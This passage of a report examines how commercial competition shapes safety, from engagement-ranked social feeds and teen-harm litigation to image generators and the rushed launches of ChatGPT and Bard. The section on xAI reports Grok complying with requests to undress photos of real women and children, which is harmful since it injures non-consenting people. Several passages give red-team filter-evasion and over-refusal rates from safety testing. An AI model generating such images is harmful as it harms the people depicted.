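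This is good evidence that competition from TikTok caused Meta to redesign its apps, but weaker evidence that the competition caused harm, because Facebook and Instagram already ranked posts by engagement before TikTok was a threat.

Users gained a lot from the contest. They got three large supplies of free short videos, each with a recommender good enough to find the few clips on repairing a particular model of bicycle. Someone with no followers could reach a million viewers. Silberling, in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*, quotes a digital-rights campaigner who credits social media with making teenage activism possible, including the gun-control marches after the Parkland school shooting. No single company has won, and teenagers in particular move among several apps in a day.

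Safety tools got less attention than the videos. A faulty redaction in 2024 exposed parts of Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, which quoted the company's tests of a time-limit tool for teenagers. The tool reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A company that expects users to spend any time they cut from its app on rival apps has little reason to strengthen such a tool, though the exposed passages did not show TikTok giving that reason.

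### Do people like what the feed picks?

Companies can defend engagement ranking by arguing that people watch what they enjoy. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this argument with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

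The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The ranked tweets also showed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side.

Participants barely preferred the ranked tweets. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, they rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. At that difference, a typical ranked tweet would be rated higher than about 52% of recent tweets, where 50% would mean no difference. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so a company that judges a feed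 by time spent would keep the ranking.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people partly want hostility they agree with. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions could perhaps find polite ones from the other side. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

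It is less clear whether feeds change people's opinions. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 American election, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

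People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but on both Facebook and Instagram they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the ranking had also been filtering out some untrustworthy material. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Those on Instagram also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which shows that a company risks losing users' time to competitors if it alone gives up engagement ranking.

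Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes a newer experiment on nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter, that did find an effect on opinions. Turning on the ranked feed moved users' views somewhat to the right, and the change lasted after they went back to a chronological feed. If such effects persist, an experiment like Meta's, which only turned the ranking off, could miss them. But X in the 2020s and Facebook in 2020 also had different owners, users and algorithms, so this may not explain the different results.

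In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find hostile political posts in the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. They moved those posts up or down for ten days and left the rest of the feed alone. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the experiment was short and did not need X's cooperation. The result suggests that a company could make its feed less divisive without giving up ranking.

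### Using an app that one would rather did not exist

Economists usually measure the value of a free product by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) also asked American college students how much it would be worth to them if everyone, including themselves, left a social media platform. Real payments depended on some of the answers, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

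*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 brief on the study of the same name, reports that the average TikTok user wanted to be paid $59 to leave for four weeks while other students stayed. But the same users would have paid $28 for everybody to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

The two answers are consistent. If a month in which nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to a user, a month in which everyone uses it, including her, is worth −$28, because she would pay $28 for everyone to leave. Leaving while everyone else stays is $59 worse than that, or −$87, because she would miss what her friends are watching and talking about. Users therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies in the race model: she and each of her friends are better off staying, although on average they would all be better off if everyone left.

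Answers to the first question alone imply that TikTok gives the average student $59 of benefit a month, but answers to the second imply a loss of $28. Heavy use shows only that having an app is better than being the only one without it, which doesn't mean that the app makes people's lives better.

The averages include both users who were worse off because the apps existed and many who were glad to have them. About 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off, or 60% and 46% in a later version of the study, which *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* summarises. Students may value missing out differently from older people, and few of them had experienced a month in which everyone left, so they had to guess what it would be like. A student who would pay to be rid of TikTok may also have assumed that she would still have Instagram.

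Ordinary competition has trouble breaking such a trap. A company could launch a calmer app, but a student who switched to it alone wouldn't find her friends there. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that users value TikTok 33% more, and Instagram 24% more, when their peers are on it. It also reports that students without accounts would pay $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram, so the apps leave even people who never signed up worse off.

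### What is known about teenagers

Many teenagers use these apps heavily and late at night. TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that TikTok is the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it. Few researchers doubt that losing sleep is bad for teenagers.

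Teenagers who use social media heavily have worse mental health on average, but the cause is disputed. Heavy use may make some of them unhappy, and unhappy teenagers may also spend more time on their phones. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Social media could still seriously harm a minority, because an average over millions of teenagers can hide harm to a few thousand.

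The concern about "rabbit holes" is an example. A recommender offers more of whatever held someone's attention before, so a teenager who lingers on videos about sadness may get a feed full of them. Dittmer points to two Amnesty International studies in which TikTok's feed led children who had engaged with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Such tests show what the recommender offers but can't show how much it harms the viewer.

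Meta responds that teenagers' mental health problems are too complex to blame on one app. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that problematic use is real but not the same as clinical addiction.

### What juries and regulators decided

Some people with severe problems have sued the companies. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction* lists the features that jurors objected to, including infinite scroll and autoplay. The jury voted 10 to 2 and awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

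An award of $6 million is small for either company, but the same award in each of the more than 2,000 similar claims then pending in California would total more than $12 billion. The companies have since settled most of the test cases. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled one on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Settlements therefore make it harder for outsiders to learn whether fear of a rival influenced a design.

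The News International's *‘Addictive by design’* describes trial testimony that Meta prioritized young users because they are more likely to stay for years. That would give companies a good reason to compete for children, though a company without rivals would also want lifelong customers.

The largest case ended in August 2026, when Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the states had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading families about the risks. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. It accepted limits for users under 18 that only a parent can lift, and some of these will become stricter if its rivals accept similar ones. The table is based on the terms Meta (2026) announced.

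| | Meta alone | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours on Facebook and Instagram together | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Commitment to these two limits | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's payments over ten years | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

(A teenager who already splits two hours evenly between Facebook and Instagram would lose nothing under the stricter daily limit, but one who uses only Instagram would get half as long.)

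Meta explained the condition by saying that teenagers who meet a limit on one app "simply move to another." A company in the dilemma zone would reason this way. Meta agreed to pay about $5.3 billion extra if YouTube and TikTok adopted the limits and paid matching sums. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. Meta may value those rules highly, or it may expect that the condition will never be met and it won't have to pay.

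A research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, described in Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?*, supports part of Meta's argument. In phone records from 1,803 teenagers with Android phones, Meta's apps took up only about a fifth of social media time. A two-hour limit on those apps would have affected 7.7% of the teenagers, while one that also covered Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube would have affected 63.1%. These figures don't show how many teenagers would switch apps to get around a limit on Meta's apps alone. Two of the researchers had served as expert witnesses in social media lawsuits.

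By early November neither YouTube nor TikTok had joined, but TikTok had made a separate deal with Alabama with similar limits. Keller reports that TikTok will pay the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it.

The settlement also leaves the recommender mostly unchanged, and a limit on hours does not alter the model's weights. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed and switch off autoplay, but Meta may keep personalised ranking and targeted advertising, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*.

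From January 2027, a California law will ban platforms from giving users under 16 personalised feeds or autoplay. Google, Meta and TikTok each sued in November to block it, arguing that the choice of what to show is protected speech. Google also says that recommendations help young viewers find videos suitable for their age, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. Privacy campaigners object that platforms would have to check everyone's age and so collect more data about adults too.

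European regulators have also aimed at the design. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks that their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission has so far reached three preliminary findings on feeds:

- In February 2026 it found that TikTok had not dealt adequately with the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalised recommender. TikTok called this "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission* *: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*.
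- In July it reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* adds that the Commission suggested making their recommenders less focused on engagement, which would mean changing the weights.
- On 6 November it found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of rabbit holes, as the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced.

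The companies can still reply, and the Commission can fine them only if it confirms a finding. A fine could be up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings matter for other large platforms with similar feeds.

### What would a monopolist do?

Many critics blame advertising rather than competition for addictive feeds. Ava Lee of the campaign group People vs Big Tech told Computer Weekly that TikTok's addictive design is "not an accident, it's a business model". If these critics are right, a single company that owned every feed would still want people to keep scrolling.

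The timing partly supports this view. Kaley's anxiety and depression began around 2016, when she was ten, two years before TikTok opened in the United States. Facebook also started giving angry reactions extra weight before TikTok's US opening. Competition with TikTok can't have caused either, although Meta already had other rivals, such as Snapchat.

The two explanations may fit together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that if an app switched off autoplay, each user would spend 10 fewer minutes a day on it, six of which would go to a rival's app and four to sleep. If advertising earns one cent a minute, the company would lose 10 cents a day per user. A monopolist that owned both apps would lose only four cents. Suppose also that autoplay costs the owner five cents a day per user in lawsuits and bad publicity. The monopolist would then switch it off, while the company with a rival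 would keep it.

Without the lawsuits, both companies would keep autoplay. In this example, their motive is advertising revenue, and competition increases the amount a company would lose by removing autoplay. A rule that applied to every app would reduce the competing company's loss to four cents, the same as the monopolist's. Meta says it wants roughly this kind of rule.

A monopolist could be worse in other ways. Its users could not leave for a better app, so it might show them more advertisements or collect more of their data. It would also have had less reason to build Reels, which many people enjoy. The effect of competition also depends on what users do with the time they stop spending on an app. If they spent nearly all of it sleeping, having a rival would hardly matter.

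Companies that don't sell advertising also have a reason to compete for users' time. Netflix carried no advertising in 2017, when its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said it was competing with sleep. It already played the next episode automatically, because subscribers who watch a lot are less likely to cancel.

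## Image generators and the loosening of safeguards

An image generator turns a written description into a picture. The first popular ones were narrow products, but many are now part of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The companies that own these chatbots want users' time as much as the owners of social media feeds do. Many generators can also alter a photo of a real person, who may not know the program exists.

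### Four places for a safeguard

A generator learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Its developer can try to prevent harmful results at four points.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Main cost | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes violent and sexual pictures before training | Harmless pictures go too | Keeps some effect, though others can change the model |
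| Prompt filter | Refuses a request before drawing anything | Refuses some harmless requests | The user decides whether to keep it |
| Output filter | Checks the finished picture before showing it | Computing time for pictures nobody sees | The user decides whether to keep it |
| Account limits | Controls who joins and bans rule-breakers | Slower growth, and staff to review cases | There are no accounts |

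Safeguards can have unexpected side effects. When OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, it removed about 5% of the pictures, and most of those removed broke no rule. It also found that such filters removed more pictures of women than of men. An earlier model trained on filtered data drew almost only men when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filter had disproportionately removed.

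Adding a filter usually blocks more harmless requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests on thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get around the rules. With filters on prompts and finished pictures, 4.5% of the tests produced a forbidden picture. Letting the chatbot refuse as well cut this to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts modelled on real use, the extra layer made little difference. Forbidden pictures fell from 7.1% to 6.8%, and wrongful refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%.

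It can be reasonable for a developer to accept several wrongful refusals to prevent one fake nude, because a user who is wrongly refused can reword the request, while the picture may harm its victim for years. But users notice only the refusals, so they find a rival product with fewer of them more pleasant to use.

An image generator can have safeguards and still get faster. OpenAI's September 2026 model checks both the request and the finished picture, yet it is up to 50% faster than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, 1.09% of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures succeeded with the new model, compared with 1.64% with the older one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

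### The waiting list and the open release

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI first let 200 artists, researchers and other people it trusted use DALL-E 2. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced in May that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. OpenAI had asked early users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. It had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the pictures that people downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. This rate of abuse was very low, but OpenAI had chosen these users carefully, and they knew they could lose their accounts.

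In July, OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waitlist. It charged $15 for about 460 images, or roughly three cents each, on top of a free monthly allowance (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). DALL·E blocked uploads of photos with realistic faces and did not allow images of public figures or violent, adult or political content.

Midjourney, a small independent laboratory, opened its generator to the public the same month through the chat app Discord. According to iiab.live's *Stable Diffusion*, both companies kept their models on their own computers. They could therefore filter requests and close accounts.

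Stability AI, a London start-up, did the opposite in August and let anyone download Stable Diffusion, a model of a few gigabytes that could run on a good gaming computer. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and an output filter that they could adjust. The model did not block pictures of public figures, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). ActuIA reported that somebody leaked the model before the official release and that people on the forum 4chan used it to make nude pictures of celebrities, and Stability AI could not take the leaked copies back.

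On 28 September, about five weeks after the public release of Stable Diffusion, OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL-E. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) said that experience with real users had helped the company make its safety filters more robust, which made wider access possible. The announcement did not mention competitors, but a user quoted the same day in the blog post *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) thought that DALL-E had "missed the boat" while rivals emerged.

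The timing suggests that the rivals mattered, but OpenAI may have been about to open up anyway. Before Stable Diffusion was public, it had gone from 200 users to admitting 1,000 a week, and then to a million invitations. The announcement removed only the waiting list and left the filters in place. If competition hurried OpenAI, it affected how many people could use the program more than what they could make with it.

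### Cheap pictures and open research

The public benefited greatly from this contest. Within months, anyone with an internet connection could get an illustration free or for a few cents. Early users of DALL-E 2 made music videos for young cancer patients and planned illustrations for children's books. DALL-E users were making 2 million pictures a day in September 2022 and over 4 million by November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools.

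Because Stable Diffusion was open, developers could build it into their own products without asking permission, as Stability AI (2023) told Congress. Researchers could also inspect and modify its internals, which they couldn't do with DALL-E 2. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) describes how to steer the model away from offensive images. The paper does not use Stable Diffusion's own filter to measure its results, because the filter raised too many false alarms.

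No single company took the whole market. Stability AI raised $101 million two months after releasing its image generator, Midjourney kept its own following, and OpenAI has since shut down DALL-E 2 in favour of newer models. Illustrators gained less, since the programs could imitate the styles of artists who had not agreed to it. OpenAI's 2025 generator refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, a limit OpenAI called conservative.

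### How xAI tried to catch up

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main rivals started. Its chatbot, Grok, had fewer limits than some competing chatbots, and Fortune (2025) describes an "Unhinged Mode" that the company advertised as deliberately offensive. xAI later promoted a "spicy" mode for making videos.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on documents and accounts from more than half a dozen former employees, reports that Musk was bothered that Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store. From May 2025 he spent much more time at xAI and promoted "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot, as a new measure of success. Staff who had been told to skip sexual material when labelling training data now had to work with it. The company released a flirtatious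 animated companion whose instructions told it to be jealous and possessive of the user.

Safety work did not keep up. For most of 2025, two or three people at xAI were responsible for preventing major harms, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Safety staff at X, the social network that xAI owns, repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual pictures of children and celebrities. X normally found child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which misses newly generated images. Three senior people responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. That month xAI built its picture editor into X, where anyone with an account could use it.

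This is some of the most direct evidence in any of these fields that a company loosened its safeguards to catch up with rivals. It fits the tentative finding of Fernández Domingos and Han that players who are behind take more risks. But many of the witnesses were anonymous, and most had left the company. Rivalry also doesn't fully explain the loosening. OpenAI and Google were competing just as hard for users and kept much stricter limits on pictures of real people, and Musk has a long record of sexual jokes in his businesses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect a different commercial motive, that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value.

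### Counting the pictures

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over nine days, Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million pictures, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Users posted photos of women and children and asked Grok to undress them, and the results appeared publicly under the posts.

Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual:

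- The *New York Times* ran two AI models on 525,000 of the pictures, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, give a cautious estimate of 41%, or 1.8 million pictures of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 from an 11-day period. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 of children. Scaled up to the 4.6 million pictures of that period, this gives about 3 million and 23,000, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out.
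- AI Forensics, another research group, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the pictures it studied from late December, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things, but the groups agree that roughly half the output was of this kind. Musk had sued the Center in an earlier dispute, so the similar result a newspaper reached with its own data is useful corroboration.

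The figure for children is less certain. Because the sample included only 101 cases, the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from chance alone, and guessing ages from pictures adds further error. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center also counted swimwear as sexual and did not look at the original photos or find out who had consented. Some of the 3 million may therefore show adults who asked for a picture of themselves. Even if nine in ten did, 300,000 would remain. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

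### What X changed and what officials did

On 8 January, X restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but The Nation (2026) quoted a British activist who called the change "the monetization of abuse", since using the tool now required an $8 subscription. A week later, X said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothes for anyone, but Grok's separate app and website still did. xAI then promised to block such images there too, but only where they were illegal, and the *Post* found that Americans could still make them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still carried sexual deepfakes of celebrities.

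Musk said in January that he knew of no naked pictures of minors made by Grok, that it refused illegal requests, and that the company fixed any failure immediately. One person who had worked on the image generator estimated that the generator complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone during 2025.

Malaysia and other countries blocked Grok, and some lifted their bans once the company added safeguards, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). Larger regulators have been slower. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the case was still open in mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its revenue. It can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing the pictures, because the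 law doesn't cover pictures a chatbot makes for one user in private, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

The European Commission opened its own case in January and had not closed it by December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". In the United States, California's attorney general is investigating, and Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, has sued over pictures of herself.

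### Did the market punish xAI?

Customers did not punish xAI in the short run. Daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. Campaigners asked for Grok's removal from the app stores, but it rose into the top ten free apps in Apple's store. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, though he did not mention the pictures. The scandal may not explain the whole increase, since Musk was promoting a new version of Grok at the time.

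SpaceX, which bought xAI and then went public, disclosed that xAI's models made 10 billion pictures a month in early 2026. According to Herald Corp's summary of a report in The Information, two former employees said more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content. Much of that may be lawful fiction for adults. If so, xAI could have kept most of this business while refusing to undress real people, and its weak safeguards were careless and earned it relatively little.

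xAI did pay something for the scandal. Engineers left, some of them disturbed by the pornographic pictures of real people. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by a children's charity, found a pattern of disregard for child safety. The company also advertised new safety jobs after January, although Herald Corp reports that its safety team has since shrunk from about six people. But it has lost far less than Uber or Cruise did. Cruise needed a permit to operate, and officials could withdraw it within weeks. xAI needed nobody's permission to release its picture editor.

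### The people in the pictures

A woman whose neighbour uses Grok to undress her in a photo is not xAI's customer, so she has no subscription to cancel. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that staying off X doesn't protect people, because anyone can post pictures of them there. The harm is an externality, like a pedestrian's injury from a car's bad brakes, except that xAI's customer often wants the harmful result.

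Suppose looser limits bring a company 100,000 more subscribers at $8 a month, or $800,000 a month, but also harm 5,000 people a month by $1,000 each, or $5 million. The company still gains unless the victims can make it pay. If one in twenty sues and wins, an average award above $3,200 makes the looser limits unprofitable. If only one in a thousand does, the average award has to exceed $160,000. Victims often don't know who made a picture or can't afford a lawyer, so few would win in court and small awards would not deter the company.

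The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms must also remove such a picture within 48 hours of a victim's valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't. This gives victims some power over companies that earn nothing from them. But a victim has to find the picture first, and thousands of people may have seen it by then. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual acts. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused full nudity but put people in tiny bikinis. Many of the January pictures would probably fall outside the Act.

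A second American bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue those who make or spread such fakes for a fixed $150,000 without having to prove how much they lost. The Senate passed it in January 2026. It is less clear whether a company would have to pay when its program made the fake at a user's request.

In December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make sexually explicit pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Such a ban can prevent harm before it happens, and like the FDA's entry rules, it applies to careful and careless sellers alike. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones against X.

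### Lawful pictures that filters block

City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* reported that Musk accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship" and that an American official compared a possible ban on X to Russian policy. These complaints are a poor defence of digitally undressing strangers, but filters do block plenty of lawful work. In 2022 a cartoonist could not use DALL-E 2 to draw a president, because OpenAI blocked images of public figures and political content. OpenAI dropped its general block on adult public figures in 2025, citing satire and political speech among the benefits. It still lists religious satire among the things its 2026 safeguards should prevent, though mocking a religion is legal in most democracies.

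Filters also misidentify people. In 2025 OpenAI barred users from editing realistic photos of children, and set its age detector to treat doubtful cases as children. In its tests, the detector caught 97% of the children, but one in five of the photos it labelled as showing a child did not. A young-looking woman could therefore be unable to edit her own holiday picture. Restricting some adults in this way seems justified to protect children.

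Competition lets a cartoonist whose request is refused go to another company or run an open model at home. It gives the same options to a neighbour who wants to turn someone's photo into a sexual picture. A rule against sexual pictures of real people without their consent would stop the neighbour but not the cartoonist, whereas a ban on all public figures or all political subjects stops both.

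## How specialised AI led into the race for general models

The companies whose chatbots now include image generators got much of what they needed, including staff, chips, training methods and money, from earlier competition to build narrow systems.

### A photo contest and an auction

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly public contest to identify what a photo shows. Programs chose from 1,000 categories and had five guesses per photo. The Toronto program missed the right answer on 15.3% of photos, and the runner-up on 26.2%. The Toronto team trained its network in about a week on two Nvidia graphics cards designed for video games.

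That December the three men auctioned their new company, which had no products. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and a London start-up called DeepMind bid for it. The reporter Cade Metz writes in his book *Genius Makers* that Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind had taught a program to play Atari games using only the screen and the score. Facebook had also wanted the company, so the founders could set conditions, and press reports said that Google agreed to create an ethics board. Competition between buyers helped safety, at least formally, but Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

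### What carried over

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo could only play Go, but it ran on chips that could run many kinds of neural network. Google's engineers had designed these chips for everyday products. In a 2017 paper, the engineers recalled an estimate that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google now trains its general models on later versions of the same chips.

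Google's lead also gave others a reason to enter. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men founded OpenAI with others that December, and Sutskever left Google to lead OpenAI's research. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI also began with games. In 2019 its program beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game. OpenAI had trained the program through trial and error with an algorithm called PPO, which it later used to train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

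Google's work on translation produced a design that its rivals used to build general models. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, a type of neural network that weighs how much each word in a passage matters to every other word. They tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, and it beat earlier systems after much less training. Learning to translate this way requires examples of the same text in two languages, but a transformer that only predicts the next word can learn from almost any text. OpenAI trained its first GPT model to do this a year later. All eight researchers had left Google by 2023.

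Language models need enormous amounts of text for training, and a narrow program helped OpenAI get some of it. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had used its speech-recognition program, Whisper, to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. The labelled photos from the ImageNet contest, by contrast, were of little use for training language models.

The research also needed years of funding while it earned little. Google's advertising business paid for DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019. OpenAI had no such parent, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. An email from the month before, released in a government antitrust case against Google, helps explain the investment. In it, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, admitted to his chief executive that he had been wrong to dismiss the game-playing contests. He wrote that the other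 laboratories had since used the computing systems behind those contests to build language models, and that Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce one of Google's.

Scott was writing privately, before anyone knew how well chatbots would sell, so his email is good evidence that narrow contests prepared companies for the general one. But winning narrow contests did not guarantee that a company would lead in general models. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, pointed out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patents in fields such as machine learning. Of the three, only Google now makes some of the strongest general models. Because Google published the transformer, a company with enough money and a few of the right people could catch up without having won a narrow contest.

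### Google waits and OpenAI launches

Google had a capable chatbot by 2020 and an improved one, LaMDA, in 2021. Two of its engineers wanted to release a chatbot to the public. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, executives refused several times because it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, and the two men left to found their own company. Google also had a commercial reason for caution, because a chatbot that gives a single answer has less room for advertisements than a search page.

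OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The *New York Times* later reported that managers had told staff in mid-November to get a chatbot out quickly, partly because they worried that a rival might release one first. The staff used an updated version of a two-year-old model and finished in 13 days. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January. The public got free help with writing, programming and homework, but also false answers that sounded as confident as true ones.

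Google's managers declared a "code red". In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a "green lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews. In March two of Google's reviewers recommended against releasing its chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director removed the recommendation from the document, according to people who spoke to the newspaper. She said that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks, and that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether to launch. Google released Bard that month and called it an experiment.

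Microsoft executive Sam Schillace was blunter in an internal email, writing that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He thought the first company with a product wins in the long run, and that it may be only weeks ahead of the next.

This is stronger evidence about competition than investigators found for Uber's crash in Tempe. Documents from the time directly concern safety review, and the change came within weeks of a rival's launch. Google had also been holding back a similar product for two years, which gives a rough idea of what it would have done without ChatGPT. The evidence doesn't show how much harm the faster review caused. Some of Google's earlier caution may have been excessive, since it protected the company's reputation and advertising as well as the public.

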